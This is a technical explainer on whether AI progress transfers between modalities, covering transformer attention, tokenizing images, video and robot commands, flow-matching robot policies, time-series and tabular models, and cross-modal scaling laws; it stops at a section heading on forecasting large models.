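# Whether AI progress in one modality transfers to others: text, images, video and robotics

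## What it means for progress to transfer between modalities

A modality is a kind of data that AI systems work with, such as text, images, video, sound or the movements of robots. Until about 2020, most modalities had their own research community and type of program. Since then, one type, the transformer, has spread from text to nearly all of them. AI forecasters often cite this spread as a sign that progress is general, meaning that whatever improves a chatbot should eventually improve image generators, speech recognisers and robots too.

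Whether progress transfers matters because the modalities have such unequal resources. The internet holds trillions of words but almost no recordings of what a robot's motors did. If progress carries over, the long record of improvement in text is evidence about robots too; otherwise, robots could stay clumsy for years while chatbots keep improving. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola argues that if language models could control robots well, robotic ability might rise faster than people expect, because a model already running in the cloud could use any robot with an internet connection, with no new sensors or chips on the robot. Isola adds that such control is still slow and may be less reliable than established robot software. Companies are already making decisions whose success depends on whether progress transfers. In November 2026 OpenAI dissolved its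 independent robotics team and moved the researchers into other divisions to prioritize general-purpose models, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026).

### Models, tokens and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture determines which numbers in the calculation feed into which others. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word in a text. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits, one half gives 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. Researchers report the average over a large amount of text.

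The model predicts tokens, which are units of input or output. A token can be a piece of a word, a small square patch of an image, a slice of a sound recording or a single robot command. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list with information from the other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. This operation doesn't depend on what the tokens represent, so engineers could try it on images too.

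Most large models are trained in two stages. Pretraining is broad and uses as much data as the makers can gather. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as answering customers' questions or recognising plant diseases. It needs little data because the pretrained weights already hold much of what the task requires. Researchers measure the result with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that laboratories can compare their models. ImageNet, for example, measures how many photographs a model sorts correctly into 1,000 classes.

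### Separate fields until about 2020

Lucas Beyer's lecture *Transformers*, from his time at Google Research, describes the period before transformers as one architecture per "community". Vision had convolutional networks, which slide the same small filter over every part of an image. Language had recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Speech had deep belief nets. Robots mostly ran on code that engineers wrote for each task, according to Toropov (2026) in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*. Some of these designs had built-in assumptions about the data. The design of a convolutional network, for instance, assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

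The architectures used in different areas of AI converged quickly. In *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible*, Andrej Karpathy (2021) recalled that a decade earlier nobody could read papers across these areas, and observed that the architectures had begun to look identical over the previous two years or so. The change reached vision later than language. In October 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) still described convolutional architectures as dominant in vision. The same paper introduced the Vision Transformer, a language architecture that reads an image as a sequence of patches.

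Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) compared the transformer to a new hammer that turns into a saw with a few attachments. The comparison is good, but practice driving nails with such a tool would not make a carpenter's sawing straighter. Likewise, a shared architecture is little evidence by itself that training in one modality improves performance in another.

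### Four things that can transfer

Transfer of method means that the same architecture and training procedure work on a new modality when a model is trained from scratch. The Vision Transformer is a clear example. It uses a standard language architecture with as few changes as possible and was trained only on labelled images. It had never processed text, so knowledge of language could not have helped it.

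Scaling behaviour transfers when performance in a new modality improves with scale along the same kind of curve as in the original one. Such a curve is described by a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data or its compute (the amount of calculation used in training). *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that one transformer architecture scaled smoothly on text, images, video, text paired with images, and mathematical problems, with minimal changes to its settings. A method could transfer even if its scaling behaviour did not. For example, a transformer might match the best image network at a modest size and then stop improving, while a text transformer keeps improving with every doubling in size.

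Knowledge transfers between modalities when training on one modality's data makes a model better, or quicker to train, in another. The model usually carries this knowledge in its weights. The standard example is a robot policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions) built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes RT-2, a robot policy from 2023, as carrying knowledge from vision-language pretraining into robot control by treating actions as tokens. Such a policy may pick a corkscrew off a table without ever having seen a robot lift one, because captioned photographs taught it what a corkscrew looks like. However, the vision-language model could not have moved the arm without first training on robot data.

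In this report, transfer means that progress in one modality carries over to another. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) distinguishes adaptation across domains, such as from photographs to cartoons, from adaptation across modalities, such as from language to vision. A photo classifier that also works on cartoons has generalised within one modality, which is a more modest achievement.

Transfer of ability means that a general-purpose model can perform a task in a modality without having been trained for it there. The plainest example is a chatbot that controls a robot arm unaided. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with demonstrations of office work and 3D modelling, and within days it proved able to paint a bridge with a cheap robot arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). *JustRUA* (2026) distinguishes such models from RT-2's descendants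 because they get no robot training, whereas the descendants get a lot.

The four kinds of transfer differ in how much new data each one saves. If only the method transfers, a robotics company must still collect all the robot data the transformer needs, and the success of chatbots only helps it choose an architecture. If the scaling behaviour also transfers, the company can estimate in advance how well a model will perform with a given amount of data. Transfer of knowledge reduces the amount of robot data needed, and transfer of ability removes the need for any, at least for tasks the general-purpose model can already do. Transfer of ability therefore implies transfer of knowledge, since the model must have learned from other data what it uses to steer the robot arm, but knowledge can transfer without ability.

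### Better than what?

Every claim of transfer compares what happened with something that did not happen, and the missing half differs from one kind to the next.

The test of whether a method transfers is how it compares with the best specialised architecture, given the same data and compute. The result can reverse depending on the amount of data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformer was a few percentage points behind convolutional networks of similar size after training on 1.3 million images, but ahead of a very large one after both had trained on the same 300 million. A claim that transformers work on images therefore needs to specify the scale of the training data.

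A claim about scaling behaviour requires a series of models in each modality, from small to large. Their losses can't be compared directly across modalities, because a patch of sky and a piece of a word are not equally predictable, so a loss of 2 bits means something different for each. The curves of loss against model size can still have the same shape. But even if two modalities follow the same kind of formula, they may differ greatly in how much a tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss.

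Testing whether knowledge transfers between modalities requires two models with identical data in the target modality, only one of which has also trained on the other modality. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment of this design. Every model trained on 50 billion tokens of visual data, plus between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text. As the amount of text increased, scores on all the tests of visual understanding rose steadily and the loss in image generation fell. These gains came with the visual data held fixed, but not the compute, since the model with the most text processed five times as many tokens as the model with none. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 200 billion more tokens of images would have helped more, which is the question that matters to someone with a fixed budget and plenty of images.

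Researchers can also test for transfer by removing information from the training data. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) joined a pretrained language model to a pretrained image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numbers the language model can use. They gradually removed hypernyms, broader category words such as "bird" for a sparrow, from the data used to train the two models to work together, until none remained. The combined model could still name the category of a pictured object, so it must have drawn on what the language model had learned from text. When the researchers scrambled which images went with which labels, this ability survived only if the images within each category still looked much alike.

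Transfer of ability is the hardest to establish, because a robot system has many parts and any of them may be responsible for its success. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a general-purpose model plans and a separately trained policy executes, it is hard to credit the success to the general-purpose model. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two rules for its tests: the language model must control the robot without a learned policy in between, and it must not be fine-tuned for the robot or the task. Ordinary software may still convert a target position into joint angles. The paper also tests several models with the same software. Astra succeeded in 22% of trials and GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, in under 1%, so the software cannot explain Astra's result.

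Transfer also requires that nobody trained the model for the task beforehand, which outsiders cannot check for a commercial model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video and leaves the box for other modalities empty, which suggests that the company did not count robot data as a separate category. But robot commands written out as text would fall under text, and OpenAI also says that it and its vendors create data to improve the models on a wide variety of tasks. Zhang and colleagues concede that they could not measure, let alone exclude, benchmark-related material in Astra's pretraining. One remedy is to invent a task, as Berman, Ilie and colleagues did in *Claude plays robotics* (2026). They knew that classic control problems such as balancing a pendulum appear often in training data, so they built a pinball-like game that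 could not have been in any model's training data, in which the player keeps a ball in the air with flippers. Success on a game like that is much better evidence of transfer than success on the pendulum.

### Ten times the compute for both

Suppose text and image research share no data, models or architecture. Chips get cheaper, and within a few years each field trains its largest model with ten times as much compute as before. If error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.1 in text and −0.2 in images, text error drops by about 21% and image error by about 37%. The two errors fall together over time because both fields use more compute. Whether this counts as transfer depends on whether the term includes gains from a shared cause.

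In this example, no knowledge, ability or method has transferred between text and images. The image error would still have dropped by 37% if nobody had worked on text. Progress in the two fields has a common cause, but neither drove the other. In both fields, though, error falls along the same kind of curve as compute increases, which was not guaranteed. The example therefore shows only the transfer of scaling behaviour.

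A forecaster can still use the correlation. As long as both fields keep receiving compute, improvement in text is a fair sign of improvement in images, unless it comes from something other than this shared cause. A better collection of mathematics texts, for example, will improve the text model but not the image model. Because both fields depend on compute, a chip shortage will slow them at the same time. A field that lacks the data to make use of ten times the compute will stop improving in step with the others, which is an obvious worry for robotics.

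If a text researcher instead invents a better training procedure and image researchers adopt it the following year, that is transfer of method, even though the graph might look the same as before. Without the text field, the image researchers would have had to find the procedure themselves or go without it.

Released models combine several possible sources of improvement. OpenAI says it trained Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. If such a model is better than its predecessor at both reading charts and writing, the text, images and compute may all have increased at once, so comparing the two models cannot show which increase improved the chart reading. That requires an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the others fixed, and companies rarely publish such experiments on their largest models.

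## How one architecture handles text, images, video and robot actions

Transfer of method is the best established of the four kinds of transfer, because engineers now train transformers on almost every sort of data. Attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, works on any kind of token, but transformers have a mixed record against other designs.

### Attention step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translating between languages. Most earlier translation networks combined attention with recurrence, the running summary described above, but the transformer dropped the recurrence.

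Each token enters a layer as a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model). The layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sequence, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A high score marks a relevant token. The layer then divides each score by the square root of the key's length, d_k, and applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For the whole sequence at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is:

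Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose a sequence has three tokens and the scores for one of them, after the division, are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the output comes from the first token's value. The division keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, raw scores for random vectors of 64 numbers would typically be around 8 in size, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to a single token, which slows learning.

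The original model runs eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel so that each can pick up different relations between tokens. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to the token's vector, and the model stacks several such layers. When a transformer generates text, a mask sets the weights of later tokens to zero so that the model can't copy the word it is supposed to predict.

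The attention formula does not depend on the order of the tokens, so shuffling the input only shuffles the output vectors. Transformers therefore start by adding a position encoding to each token, which is a vector that depends on the token's place. Vaswani and colleagues used sine and cosine waves of different lengths, and found that learned position vectors worked almost equally well. This property helps attention move between modalities, since a grid of image patches needs different position vectors but the same attention code.

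The drawback of attention is that doubling the length of a sequence quadruples the computation, because a sequence of n tokens has n² pairs. A recurrent network's computation grows only in proportion to length, but the network has to process the tokens one after another. Attention handles them all at once, in large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very quickly.

### Turning each modality into tokens

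Text is the easiest modality to handle. A tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in the original English–German Transformer), and each entry has its own learned vector.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut an image of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 196 tokens and about 38,000 pairs for attention to weigh. Treating every pixel as a token would give 50,176 tokens and 2.5 billion pairs. Each patch holds 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and one learned matrix converts them into a token vector. Each patch also has a position vector. These vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, but after training, nearby patches have similar ones. Position encodings designed for two dimensions brought no significant improvement.

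Video adds a time dimension. A common scheme cuts 16 frames into blocks two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels wide, so a clip becomes 8 × 196 = 1,568 tokens of 1,536 numbers each. That is eight times as many tokens as one image and 64 times as many pairs, so long videos take a lot of computation. Sharper images also need more computation. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compared training on X-rays of 512 and 1,024 pixels a side. The larger X-rays have four times the pixels and sixteen times the pairs of patches. At that size, one pass through the data took 7.9 times as long for a vision transformer, but 3.6 times as long for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

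A model that generates images one token at a time, as a language model generates text, also needs a finite vocabulary of image pieces. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution. An encoder network turns the picture into a grid of vectors, and a second step replaces each vector with the number of the nearest entry in a learned codebook, which in their case has 4,096 entries. A decoder network turns the numbers back into a picture. Images have no reading order, and earlier models generated the tokens row by row, which separates a patch from the one directly below it. Tian and colleagues instead had the transformer predict a very coarse version of the whole image and then increasingly fine ones, producing all the tokens of each version at once. On ImageNet this cut the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images differ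 statistically from real ones, from 18.65 to 1.73. Next-token prediction did carry over from text to images, but it worked much better when each step predicted a finer version of the whole image instead of a single token.

Robot commands can also become tokens, and RT-2 represents each command as eight of them. Three tokens give the movement of the robot's hand, three give its rotation and one gives the opening of the gripper. Software sorts each of these seven values into one of 256 equal bins. The eighth token signals whether to stop. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way in a step, each movement bin covers about 0.8 millimetres. This scheme lets a language model output actions without any new components, but the model has to produce the tokens one after another, so sixteen commands would take 128 predictions.

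### Diffusion transformers and flow matching

Many image, video and robot models generate continuous numbers instead of using a vocabulary. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image is left. Early diffusion models usually did this with a convolutional network called a U-Net. A diffusion transformer uses a transformer instead, with noisy patches as its tokens. Because it updates every patch at every step, it needs no reading order. According to Tian and colleagues, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora are built on this design.

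Flow matching is a closely related way to train such a network. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, use it for robot control. A training example A is a chunk of consecutive commands from a demonstration. The training program draws random noise ε of the same shape and a time τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. In between it moves along a straight line, at a constant velocity of A − ε. The network v receives the mixture and the time, together with features of the camera images and the instruction (Z), the state of the robot (s) and the type of robot body (e). It learns to predict the velocity by minimising the average squared error:

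L = E ‖v(A^τ, τ | Z, s, e) − (A − ε)‖²

For example, if a number in a demonstration is 4 and the noise value is −2, the mixture a quarter of the way from the noise to the demonstration is −0.5, and the velocity is 6. To generate an action, the policy starts from noise and repeatedly adds a fraction of the predicted velocity. With four steps and perfect predictions, the number would go from −2 to −0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4.

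The network's predictions can't be perfect, because many demonstrations could have led to the same noisy mixture, and the network learns the average of their velocities. That average becomes more specific as the noise shrinks, so the policy takes several steps. Human demonstrators also often differ. If some reach around a cup on the left and others on the right, a network trained with squared error to output one action directly will learn the average and hit the cup. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to either side.

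In ScaleVLA, a large vision-language model processes the images and the instruction once, and a separate diffusion transformer with 32 layers produces the actions. Each future command is one token containing all of that command's numbers, so the numbers aren't sorted into bins. Some of the transformer's layers apply attention among the commands and the robot's state. Others apply cross-attention, with queries from the commands and keys and values from the vision-language model's features. The transformer outputs a velocity for the whole chunk of commands, and four steps turn noise into finished commands. In the tabletop tests, a chunk contained 16 commands, and the robot carried out eight before the policy generated a new chunk. The diffusion transformer took about 70 milliseconds per chunk.

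### What stays specific to each modality

The attention code is the same everywhere, but several other parts are not. These are typical choices:

| Modality | Token | Position | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | piece of a word | place in the text | predict the next token |
| Image recognition | patch of pixels | place in a grid | predict a label or fill in hidden patches |
| Image generation | codebook entry or noisy patch | place in a grid, sometimes also scale | predict the next tokens or remove noise |
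| Video | block of pixels across frames | place in the frame and in time | fill in hidden blocks or remove noise |
| Robot actions | binned number or whole command | place in the chunk | predict the next token or the velocity |
| Time series | stretch of measurements | place in time | predict a range of future values |

A training objective that works well in one modality can work less well in another. Language models learn from unlabelled text by filling in missing words, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a model to fill in hidden image patches. It reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points better than without pretraining but 4 points worse than after pretraining on labelled images. Later versions of the idea did much better. For medical scans, *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) found that filling in hidden parts was the best of the pretraining methods compared.

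The shape of the network also varies. The largest of the original Vision Transformers has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers. Tian and colleagues' image generator sets the vector length at 64 times the number of layers, so a 30-layer network has vectors of 1,920 numbers. Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 alternates between layers that apply attention across time and layers that apply it across variables, such as temperature and electricity demand. A team that brings transformers to a new modality can reuse the core design but has to work out the rest.

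### Convolutional networks and the role of data

The Vision Transformer trailed convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images but outperformed them after training on 300 million. To study the change in between, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the larger collection. On 9 million images, a small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed, but from 90 million images upward it did better. They argue that built-in assumptions about images help when data is scarce, while a network with enough data can learn the relevant patterns itself. At the largest scale, the best transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. A large convolutional network pretrained on the same labelled images reached 87.54% and needed four times as much compute. Another, which used those images without their labels, reached 88.4% but needed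 about five times as much compute as the transformer.

Those convolutional networks followed an older design, however. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which performed as well as or better than similar-sized Swin Transformers, a leading vision design of the time, after both had pretrained on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained a purely convolutional network at a much larger scale, using about 4 billion labelled images and roughly 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. It reached 90.3% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. They estimated that a vision transformer scoring 90.2% would have needed about 120,000 core-hours. The comparison is imperfect because the transformer results came from earlier papers that used a slightly smaller dataset, and the convolutional network was optimised for that particular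 chip. Still, the result removed the main evidence that transformers make better use of very large datasets.

The two designs have coexisted since. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a vision model with 7 billion parameters (weights), then trained smaller vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks to imitate it, a process called distillation. Harsy and colleagues pretrained one network of each type on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans. The convolutional network was better at segmentation, or outlining organs and tumours, across 34 datasets, and was the only pretrained model in the comparison to beat nnU-Net, a strong convolutional system that trains from scratch on each dataset. The transformer was better at retrieving similar scans and writing reports. It also had the best average rank in classification, but its lead was within the margin of error, and a rival convolutional model had almost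 the same average score. On satellite images, *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) found that a ConvNeXt encoder detected changed buildings more accurately than either a vision transformer with 840 million parameters or a smaller one pretrained on satellite images. In these results, convolution does well where exact location matters.

### Forecasting

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a household's hourly electricity use. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that transformers are less suited to such data than they seem. They compared five transformer forecasters with a one-layer model that predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values. On nine datasets, including traffic, weather and exchange rates, the simple model usually had 20 to 50% less error than the best transformer. For exchange rates, even repeating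 the last known value beat every transformer. Zeng and colleagues attributed these results to attention's indifference to order. Order matters more in a series of numbers than in a sentence, where a few words can change places with little loss of meaning.

PatchTST, a later transformer, partly fixed this problem by grouping neighbouring measurements into patches and using those as tokens. In 918 experiments on financial data, *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) ranked it second, while a linear model with about 1,000 parameters came fifth. On the usual benchmarks, though, a model with 10,000 to 50,000 parameters can match PatchTST, according to a review of the debate in *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026). Transformers that train on one dataset at a time gain little from their size in forecasting.

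Pretraining on huge collections of time series made a bigger difference. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) trained a plain transformer on real series containing about 230 billion measurements, plus artificial series. Without any training on the test series, it was statistically level with the leading specialised forecasters. A richer mix of training data helped more than a larger model. However, the richest mix overlapped with about a quarter of the test cases, so some of the gain may come from the model having already seen test data.

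*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared classical statistical methods with TimesFM-3, a pretrained model with 330 million parameters that uses stretches of 32 measurements as tokens. Because public test data may have appeared in a model's training data, the study used 7,200 new series generated from nine known mathematical processes. Neither approach was better overall. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given kind of series, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error on some kind. But when the data followed the seasonal pattern that ARIMA, a classical method, assumes and covered at least four seasonal cycles, ARIMA was 21 to 24% more accurate. TimesFM-3 is thus a safe choice for short forecasts of an unfamiliar series, but a poor substitute for a correct formula. The study's four other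 pretrained models were less reliable. Pretrained models do much better against very simple baselines, such as extending a straight line. TimesFM-3 led most of the tests in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026).

As of November 2026, ci-proto is the most accurate pretrained forecaster on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, and it does not use attention along time. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) describes how it carries information through time with a linear recurrence, a running summary with an update rule simple enough for chips to process in parallel. It applies attention only between variables. The computing resources it needs grow in proportion to the length of the history. In one test, the model had to forecast electricity use during a planned power cut when the only earlier power cut was up to 2 million minutes, or 3.8 years, in the past.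 Its forecast was almost exact, and it used 21 gigabytes of memory. Four of the five transformers tested ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte chip before reaching that length. Only ci-proto had been fine-tuned for long histories, so the test is a fair comparison of memory use but not of accuracy.

### Tables

Neural networks took longer to work well on tables, such as hospital records with one row per patient, than on images. The standard tools for tables are tree-based models, which combine hundreds of small decision trees that split the rows by thresholds such as "age over 60". In 2022 Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared these models with neural networks, including transformers, on 45 datasets. The tree-based models still did better at around 10,000 rows.

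TabPFN reversed this result for small tables. It is a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table that includes some rows with known answers, it predicts the missing answers in one pass, without changing its weights. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that it beat tuned tree-based models on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest rivals tuned for four hours. By 2026, versions of TabPFN were also being used for forecasting, and both Wen and colleagues' comparison and the ci-proto comparison included them among the rival models. Large tables are harder for it, because the computation needed for attention between rows grows with the square of the number of rows. The transformers that lost to trees in 2022 also used attention, so the architecture alone cannot explain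 TabPFN's success, which depended on a new way of training.

### Special suitability or accumulated effort

The transformer may have spread because attention is unusually well suited to learning from any kind of data, or because hardware makers, software developers and researchers concentrated on the first design that scaled well.

There is good evidence for the second explanation. Vaswani and colleagues chose their form of attention partly because fast matrix-multiplication code already existed for it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the standard design because attention variants made for images had not scaled well on modern chips, and partly so that efficient language-model code would run almost unchanged. Every improvement to that code then made it easier to apply the architecture to the next modality. Rival architectures lacked this help, but convolutional networks matched transformers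 at image recognition when researchers gave them comparable compute. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model.

But most designers who set out to replace attention still keep some of it, which suggests that effort is not the whole explanation. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) lists recent hybrid language models, including Nemotron Nano and Kimi Linear, that replace many attention layers with operations that need less computation. In the paper's own language-model experiments, 3 of the 24 layers still use attention, in line with current practice. Likewise, ci-proto drops attention along time but keeps it between variables. The best designs seem to use these lighter operations where the layout of the data is known in advance, as with consecutive hours or neighbouring pixels, and attention where a model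 must relate things that have no fixed arrangement, such as the words of an instruction and the regions of a camera image. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that vision transformers have a practical advantage, because similar components work across several modalities.

Wide adoption is therefore strong evidence that general-purpose networks with few built-in assumptions can learn from many kinds of data, but much weaker evidence that this particular network is the best one for each. That should probably reassure forecasters, since progress would not stop if something more efficient replaced attention. It is less reassuring for robotics, because having few built-in assumptions is an advantage when data is plentiful, but robot data is scarce. A robot policy trained from scratch is therefore closer to the Vision Transformer trained on 9 million images than to the one trained on 300 million.

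## Scaling laws for images, video and sound

To find out whether transformers keep improving with scale in a modality, researchers fit a scaling law to the losses of a series of models. The usual formula is:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and L(C) is the lowest loss that any of the models reaches with that compute. L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute went into training. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. In the earlier example of ten times the compute, α was 0.1 for text and 0.2 for images, and L∞ was zero.

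Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C. On a chart with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α, the pattern researchers look for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because the slope can vary between experimental settings.

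The loss has a floor because the data is not fully predictable. Most sentences, for example, could continue with several different words, and even a perfect model could only give each word its true probability. The perfect model's loss is the entropy of the data, and the reducible loss measures how far a real model's probabilities are from the true ones. Diffusion models also have a floor, because the network can only predict averages, as described above for flow matching. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) estimates this floor separately and fits the power law to the loss above it.

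### The founding study

Most later work builds on *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, which Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They took their language results from GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, and trained their own next-token predictors, with about 12,000 to 3 billion parameters, for images, video, captioned images and maths problems.

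The images came from a collection of about 100 million web photographs. A 32 × 32 pixel photograph became 3,072 tokens, one for each colour value of each pixel. Photographs at 64 × 64 pixels first went through an encoder with a codebook, as did the frames of about 100 hours of web video. A program generated the maths problems, which included arithmetic, calculus and probability.

The formula fitted all these kinds of data, with a different floor and exponent for each. The exponents translate directly into costs. Halving the reducible loss takes k times as much compute, where k^(−α) = ½, so k = 2^(1/α). The last column of this table applies that to the published exponents:

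| Data | Exponent α | Extra compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Maths problems | 0.17 | 59 times |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Video | 0.14 | 141 times |
| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, as 1,024 codebook tokens | 0.12 | 323 times |
| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, as 256 codebook tokens | 0.11 | 545 times |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 1,024 times |

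Suppose a laboratory has spent $10,000 training a video model and $10,000 training a model of 32 × 32 images. At constant prices, halving the reducible loss would cost $1.4 million for video and about $10 million for images. Halving it again would cost $200 million for video and more than $10 billion for images. Although the exponents differ by only 0.04, images would cost about 7 times as much as video for the first halving and about 52 times as much for the second.

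The benefit of more compute also depends on the floor, the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. With one petaflop-day of compute (10^15 operations a second for a day), the fitted loss for 32 × 32 images is about 2.35 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), of which only 0.14 is reducible. Using 1,024 times as much compute lowers the total to 2.28, a fall of 3%. For video, 141 times as much compute lowers the total from 1.17 to 1.06, a fall of 9.5%.

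The photographs alone cover the whole range of exponents in the table, from 0.10 to 0.19, depending on their resolution and encoding. Images therefore have no single rate of improvement to compare with video's. Language is even harder to compare. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor for its loss, so its exponent of 0.048 describes the fall of the whole loss.

### Dividing compute between model size and data

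The compute needed to train a transformer is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.64 and 0.75 for every kind of data they tested, which was closer agreement than they had expected. At an exponent of 0.7, a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model five times as large on twice as many tokens.

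That apparently universal rule did not last. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) recounts how the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues changed the estimated exponent for text from 0.73 to 0.5 in 2022. At 0.5, model and dataset should each become about three times as large when compute grows tenfold. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) says that Henighan and colleagues estimated the results of short training runs from the intermediate losses of longer ones, which exaggerates the benefit of larger models. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) cites a different explanation for the earlier text estimate, that its parameter count left out the tokens' learned vectors. Henighan and colleagues also left them out. They used the same methods on every modality, so some of the agreement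 between their exponents may come from the methods.

Newer estimates vary but are mostly closer to 0.5. Yan and colleagues trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel and found 0.55 at a resolution of 32 × 32, and larger values at higher resolutions. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found 0.50 for models that turn text into images by flow matching.

Pearce and colleagues showed that these exponents depend heavily on the tokenizer. They trained transformers on recordings of 8.6 years of human play in Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four video game. Some were world models, which predicted the next frame from earlier frames and the players' controller actions. For these, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49 when the encoder turned each frame into 256 tokens, and to the power 0.62 with 540 tokens per frame. For transformers that imitated the players' actions,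 the exponent was 0.32 when each frame was a series of tokens and 0.66 when each frame was a single vector.

The amount of data needed also differs between modalities. Chinchilla's rule for text is about 20 training tokens per parameter, while Chickering and colleagues found that their image models needed about 200. A text model with a billion parameters should therefore train on about 20 billion tokens, and an image model of the same size on 200 billion, or almost 200 million pictures of 512 × 512 pixels. Yan and colleagues found that pixel-by-pixel models need 10 to 20 times as many tokens per parameter as text models, and they suggest that a single pixel carries far less meaning than a word such as "cat". The effect of dividing compute poorly between model size and training data also differs. Training an image model on twice the ideal number of tokens, at the same total compute, raised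 its loss by less than 0.5%, whereas a poor division raised the loss of the largest model in one family of language models by about 4%.

In Henighan and colleagues' experiments, images and maths problems worked best with much deeper and narrower models than language did. In language models, the ideal length of each token's vector was about 100 times the number of layers, but they used a ratio of about 10 for images, video and maths. One of their models with 400 million parameters had 128 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, whereas the language ratio would suggest about 10 layers for vectors of that length.

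### Forecasting large models from small ones

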